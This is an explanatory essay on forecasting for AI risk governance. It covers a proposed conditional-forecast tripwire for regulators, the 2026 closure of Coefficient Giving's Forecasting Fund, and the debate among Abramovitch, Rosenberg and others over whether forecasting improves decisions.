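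Most if-then commitments require safeguards after a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. AI forecasters with access to unreleased models might give an earlier warning, and they could update it every day. Abaluck wanted superforecasters to supplement the AI systems until the systems were equally accurate, as several probably were on ordinary questions by July.

His main example is a question about the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 a year earlier without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Access to GPT-7 has to be a substantial cause of the incident. This requirement removes one source of confusion by excluding disasters that would have happened without the model.

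It doesn't deal with the reasons why a company might release the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the company's final tests will probably reveal this, and the company will release it only 10 percent of the time. If it isn't, the company will release it 90 percent of the time. The chance of disaster after release is 5 percent for a dangerous model and 0.1 percent for a safe one. Only 2 of every 74 releases would then involve a dangerous model, so

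P(disaster | release) = 2/74 × 5% + 72/74 × 0.1% ≈ 0.23%.

If the company released the model whatever its tests found, the risk would be

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 1.08%.

The forecast would not trigger a tripwire set at 0.5 percent. That is fine as long as the company finishes its tests and acts on the results. But if the company takes the regulator's inaction as permission to skip the tests, the risk is more than four times the forecast.

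The tripwire creates a similar difficulty. The AI forecasters would know that the regulator stops research when the danger looks high. If asked about the risk *if research continues for a year*, they could infer that nothing alarming had happened in that time and give a low figure. The rule for ending a pause is even more vulnerable to this problem. A regulator will let work resume only when it seems safe, so on the first day of the pause, before anyone has fixed anything, the probability of disaster if work resumes could already be low.

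Careful wording would help with both problems. The regulator could ask how high the risk would be if the company carried on and nobody intervened, whatever evidence appeared, or how high it would be if the pause ended tomorrow with the models and safeguards unchanged. These questions resemble FutureSearch's decision forecasts, and they suit a regulator better than a legislature because a single agency would decide within days.

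Abaluck concedes that a regulator would ideally know how each possible response would change the risk. He argues that a high conditional forecast still shows that some action is necessary, even if it doesn't show which. That reasoning can support an emergency measure, but it is weaker support for the pause he prefers, because stopping one company might achieve little if a rival is about to release a similar model. In the GPT-7 example, the regulator could at least ask for a second forecast, conditional on OpenAI adding the safeguards, and compare that with the benefit of a pause.

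He leaves the level of the tripwire for later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. No public source shows a government or AI company adopting the scheme. Before anyone does, he wants the forecasters to show they are accurate on more frequent events, such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models. A good record on those would show that inside information helps, but not that the forecasters can estimate the effect of a pause.

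## Coefficient Giving closes its Forecasting Fund, 2026

By the time Abaluck proposed his tripwire, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for much of the earlier work on AI forecasts. The funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, had made forecasting a separate grant area only about two years before closing the fund.

### Two years as a separate fund

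Open Philanthropy's AI governance team used to handle its forecasting grants. In August 2023 the funder hired Benjamin Tereick, who had worked on forecasts of existential risk, to take them over. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the new area in February 2024, when Tereick and Javier Prieto were its only full-time staff. Tereick wanted to fund projects that would get decision makers to use forecasting, as well as forecasts that could plausibly influence their choices, but he didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising. Several forum readers doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable money, and Tereick added a note at the top of the announcement linking to a reply.

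Over time, the fund's stated aim focused more on getting forecasts used. On an early version of the fund's web page, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to support "people and organizations in the forecasting community". By 2025, it was promising to make sure forecasts reached decision makers.

The fund's last call for proposals sought AI tools that help with forecasting and sound reasoning. Proposals were due on 6 February 2026, and the planned budget was $8 million to $10 million. In that call, Coefficient Giving wrote that conditional forecasts, such as the level of emissions under a particular carbon tax, would often be more relevant to decisions than ordinary forecasts.

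On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still review the applications but expected to pay for fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, which supports work on risks from AI.

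Neither notice gives a reason. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, because Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two dates, that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. He was also still paying attention to forecasts, and cited the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI was reaching benchmarks faster than most superforecasters and domain experts had predicted. He wrote that people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had, and that the organisation's leaders were now giving that possibility more attention. This looks like conceptual use of forecasts, though the forecasts were baselines and Berger didn't link them to any particular grant.

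The change may have made forecasting grants harder to win. One forum user expected Coefficient Giving to judge forecasting grants by the same criteria as the other grants in each fund, and thought this would make them more useful. A forecasting panel on AI risk would then have to look at least as good as, for example, another grant for technical safety research. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on that research in 2025.

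### Abramovitch's case against funding forecasting

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) argued that the closure didn't go far enough and that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting altogether. Marcus Abramovitch would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, since he was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket.

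He argued that they had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which should have been enough to produce visible results, but he could find no decisions that were demonstrably better because of it. A funder that backs risky projects in the hope of a few great successes has to stop funding the ones that don't succeed, and he thought forecasting had survived because it had become part of the community's culture.

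#### Was it $100 million?

Abramovitch said he had added up entries in Open Philanthropy's grant spreadsheets. The published totals are lower than his. The fund's 2025 page listed grants worth more than $44 million, and a forum user put its grants for all of 2025 at $15.9 million. Even if the two figures don't overlap, they add up to only about $60 million.

The rest could have come from other donors, from investments in companies such as Manifold, or from grants filed under other headings. For example, Open Philanthropy filed a $116,707 contract for forecasts about meat substitutes under farm animal welfare, according to Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting*. So $100 million is possible, but nobody has published a list that adds up to it, and at least one item was wrong. Abramovitch wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, but accepted a correction from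 its director, James Newport, who said that it hadn't and that most of its income came from organisations that wanted help with their own decisions.

Abramovitch complained that most of the forecasting money went to platforms and tools, when a funder that needed forecasts would have hired teams to answer important questions. His complaint has some support, since Open Philanthropy's two large grants to Metaculus and its grant to the Maryland laboratory that ran INFER came to about $16.5 million. If he is right, the spending was a poor test of conditional forecasts commissioned for a particular decision. It would be a better argument against funding more platforms than against funding forecasts of any kind.

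#### Did decisions improve?

The public record mostly supports Abramovitch. The strongest example in AI is Open Philanthropy's own benchmarks programme, and even there nobody has shown that the forecasts changed the decision. The organiser of an essay competition that Abramovitch entered agreed on this point, writing in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* that despite all the money invested, people didn't seem to be using forecasts to make better decisions. He still wanted to revive the funding, and joked that Abramovitch was "beating a dead horse" now that the fund had closed.

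Abramovitch compared forecasting with malaria charities and campaigns to free hens from cages, which can point to lives saved and hens freed. Forecasting research can't easily meet that standard, because its benefits depend on what someone else decides. To show an improvement, researchers have to show both that the forecast changed the decision and that the new decision was better. A forum dispute over Open Philanthropy's research on the difficulty of growing meat in laboratories illustrates the difference. One person thought the research had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, while another wasn't sure it had pushed donors in the right direction.

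A staff member at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, thought it was too early to expect proof of forecasting's value. He agreed that forecasting was more popular among effective altruists than the evidence justified. But when he investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed saw accurate probabilities as a by-product of what they valued, which was finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If they are right, a study limited to decisions changed by a probability would miss much of the benefit. It would also be hard to prove that the probabilities were necessary, since a good chairman can bring out disagreements without them.

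Abramovitch's deeper complaint was that forecasters have a tool and are looking for a problem to solve with it. Mohamed Elrashid, whose essay won the competition's forecasting category, offers the less gloomy explanation that forecasters are selling the wrong product. Simile, which simulates how people will behave and markets this as help with decisions, raised $100 million in February 2026. Mantic, which sells reports containing probabilities and had received support from Open Philanthropy, raised $4 million in the fifteen months Elrashid looked at. Simile's funding suggests that businesses want help anticipating the future, though it doesn't show that the company's customers make better decisions.

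#### Did culture keep the money flowing?

This is the weakest part of the argument. Abramovitch calls it his "leading theory" and supports it by comparing forecasting with other habits of effective altruists, such as living in group houses. He doesn't cite any grant that a funder made for cultural reasons. Many people who promote forecasting enjoy it, which is a reason to check their claims carefully, but their enjoyment doesn't show that forecasting is useless.

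The closure is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, since a funder that supported forecasting for cultural reasons would have been more likely to keep the fund. Abramovitch could reply that the grants moved elsewhere within the organization. He predicted that Coefficient Giving would still make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. That is less than a third of the reported total for 2025, so his prediction could come true even if the funder cut back sharply. Newport's paying clients are further evidence that some demand comes from outside philanthropy, although he says they include AI companies, where effective altruist ideas are fairly common.

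### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, answered at length in the discussion under the essay. He said that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that he couldn't make most of the details public. His main examples vary a lot in how much use they would show even if every word is accurate:

| What Rosenberg says happened | What he has made public | Step on the scale, taking his word for it |
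|---|---|---|
| The institute informed decisions on AI companies' capability threshold policies | The work was mostly about biological and cyber risks and safeguards | Weighed in a decision |
| It advised senior US national security officials | They took an interest in a projection that AI would match top human forecasters within about a year | Received |
| It informed research at American and British agencies | It has given presentations to, or is in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI standards centre and Britain's technology department | Received |
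| It completed research that Coefficient Giving had ordered for its grantmaking | That the research exists | Commissioned and received |

The claim about company policies is the most important, but Rosenberg didn't identify a company, a forecast or a safeguard. "Informed" could mean that a safety team raised its threshold after reading a panel's estimates, or that it read them and kept the policy it had already drafted. In the national security example, officials may have been interested in AI forecasters as a technology without using any forecast to choose a policy.

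Newport similarly said that the Swift Centre had worked with leading AI companies on their decisions and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. He gave no details either.

Rosenberg also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and that he was uncertain whether it would have enough impact in future. He wrote that it was still hard to identify accurate forecasters on AI, and that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated its progress. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research reports, which often didn't exist.

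Rosenberg said that conditional forecasts of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk were often the most helpful kind for decision makers, but he listed fitting them to decision makers' needs among the field's biggest unsolved problems. For example, a panel may spend weeks estimating the effect of a safeguard that a company has already ruled out. He expects AI forecasters to help, partly because a policy researcher could give them confidential documents to work from.

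Rosenberg, who co-founded the institute, began by disclosing his interest in the outcome. Abramovitch told him to assume that this interest would lead him to overrate forecasting. But Abramovitch had kept a draft of his own essay for three years, so he had probably made up his mind before the institute published its work on safeguards.

Some critics accepted that the institute might have influenced AI companies but worried that the influence was harmful. One argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have weakened safety policies. Rosenberg replied that the private work dealt mostly with biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and domain experts had agreed fairly closely. That reduces the worry, but both groups could be wrong, and outsiders can't see whether the companies tightened or loosened their policies.

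### How much the lack of public proof shows

Outsiders know of few examples of forecasts being used, and because of confidentiality they can't easily tell whether use is rare or kept secret. The lack of known examples is stronger evidence that use is rare if real uses would often become public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a 50 percent chance that conditional forecasts have changed at least one AI company's safety policy. If they have, there is a 20 percent chance that she would have heard about it. If they haven't, she would have heard nothing. After finding no public case, she should lower her probability to

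(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

That is a small change, but if 80 percent of real uses became public, the same silence would lower her estimate to 17 percent.

The lower publication rate probably applies to intelligence agencies, which rarely explain their decisions. AI companies already publish long documents about the risks of their models and could easily mention a forecast there, so not mentioning one should count somewhat more as evidence that they don't use forecasts.

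Silence is also better evidence against widespread use than against occasional use. If there had been ten separate uses, each with a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would stay hidden is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

The real chance could be higher, because one client with a strict confidentiality rule might account for most of them. Still, someone who believes forecasts have changed dozens of AI decisions has more to explain than someone who believes they have changed two or three.

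Rosenberg's statement is some evidence that the partnerships exist, since he would be taking a risk by inventing partnerships that his funders and clients could deny. It is much weaker evidence that they changed anything, because clients are often polite to their advisers and an adviser rarely knows what a client would have done without the advice.

He also pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, RAND reports and major newspapers. Anyone can check these, unlike the private cases, but they show only that writers found the forecasts worth mentioning. The institute has set targets for increasing its prominent citations. This could lead it to favour striking numbers about catastrophe, which journalists like to quote, over duller estimates, such as how much one screening rule would help.

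### Ways to check

Rosenberg said that the institute had mostly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge the value of the work. Funders can check details that the public can't, but they also chose to pay for the work and may want to believe in it. Coefficient Giving is one of those funders, but it has given no reason for the closure and still makes some forecasting grants, so it is unclear whether the closure reflects its judgment of the case studies.

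An independent review of the private cases would be more convincing. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw them. An economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested that several organisations pool their unpublished projects and roughly estimate their impact. She was also willing to describe her own examples to an outside observer. Someone trusted by both sides could read the files and publish only counts, such as how many companies received forecasts, how many discussed them before a decision and how many have a dated earlier plan that differs from the final one. There is no public sign that anyone has done this.

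Published case studies would let readers judge for themselves. Rosenberg hopes to release more, including his reasons for thinking the influence was good. An institute will naturally publish its successes, which would bias the selection. It could reduce this bias by listing each project when it starts and later reporting what happened, even if it has to leave out the clients' names.

The economist also proposed tracking spending. A large organisation might use forecasts only in certain programmes, so she would first find the share of its budget that those programmes control, then ask how far the forecasts changed what they did. Abramovitch wanted a similar sum from the institute, covering the value of each changed decision and how much more likely the institute had made the change. Suppose forecasts raised the chance of a $20 million grant programme by 10 percentage points, and the programme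 did 25 percent more good per dollar than whatever the funder would have supported instead. The forecasts would then deserve credit for

$20 million × 0.10 × 0.25 = $500,000.

The $20 million would be easy to look up, but the other two numbers would be matters of opinion, and a forecaster who put them at 20 and 50 percent would get four times the credit. Tracking is therefore useful for setting an upper limit on how much of a budget forecasts could have directly improved. If forecasts reached only programmes that control 1 percent of a budget, they can't have directly improved the other 99 percent.

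A randomised trial is the only one of these proposals that would measure what the forecasts themselves changed. The economist said that she was planning one on how forecasts affect decisions, but she didn't mention AI. A funder could run its own. Grantmakers would write down a provisional decision on each borderline application, then a lottery would determine whether they received conditional forecasts or just took a second look. The comparison group should get ordinary advice as well, because Abramovitch's alternative to a forecasting project is asking three smart people. (The economist replied that this is itself forecasting, and that averaging even five people's estimates gives most of the benefit of a crowd.)

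If grantmakers reversed 5 percent of their decisions after ordinary advice and 15 percent after seeing forecasts, the trial would need about 140 applications in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is realistic for Coefficient Giving, whose technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. The organization could publish the totals without revealing anything about individual applicants.

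A trial like this would show whether forecasts change decisions, which no one can show now. Finding out whether the changes were improvements would take years longer, and the funder would need a common measure of success for very different projects. Such a trial also wouldn't work for a government passing one law or a company releasing one model.

In his reply, Rosenberg promised a fuller account of the institute's impact. As of early December 2026, neither that account nor an explanation from Coefficient Giving for closing the fund appears to be public.
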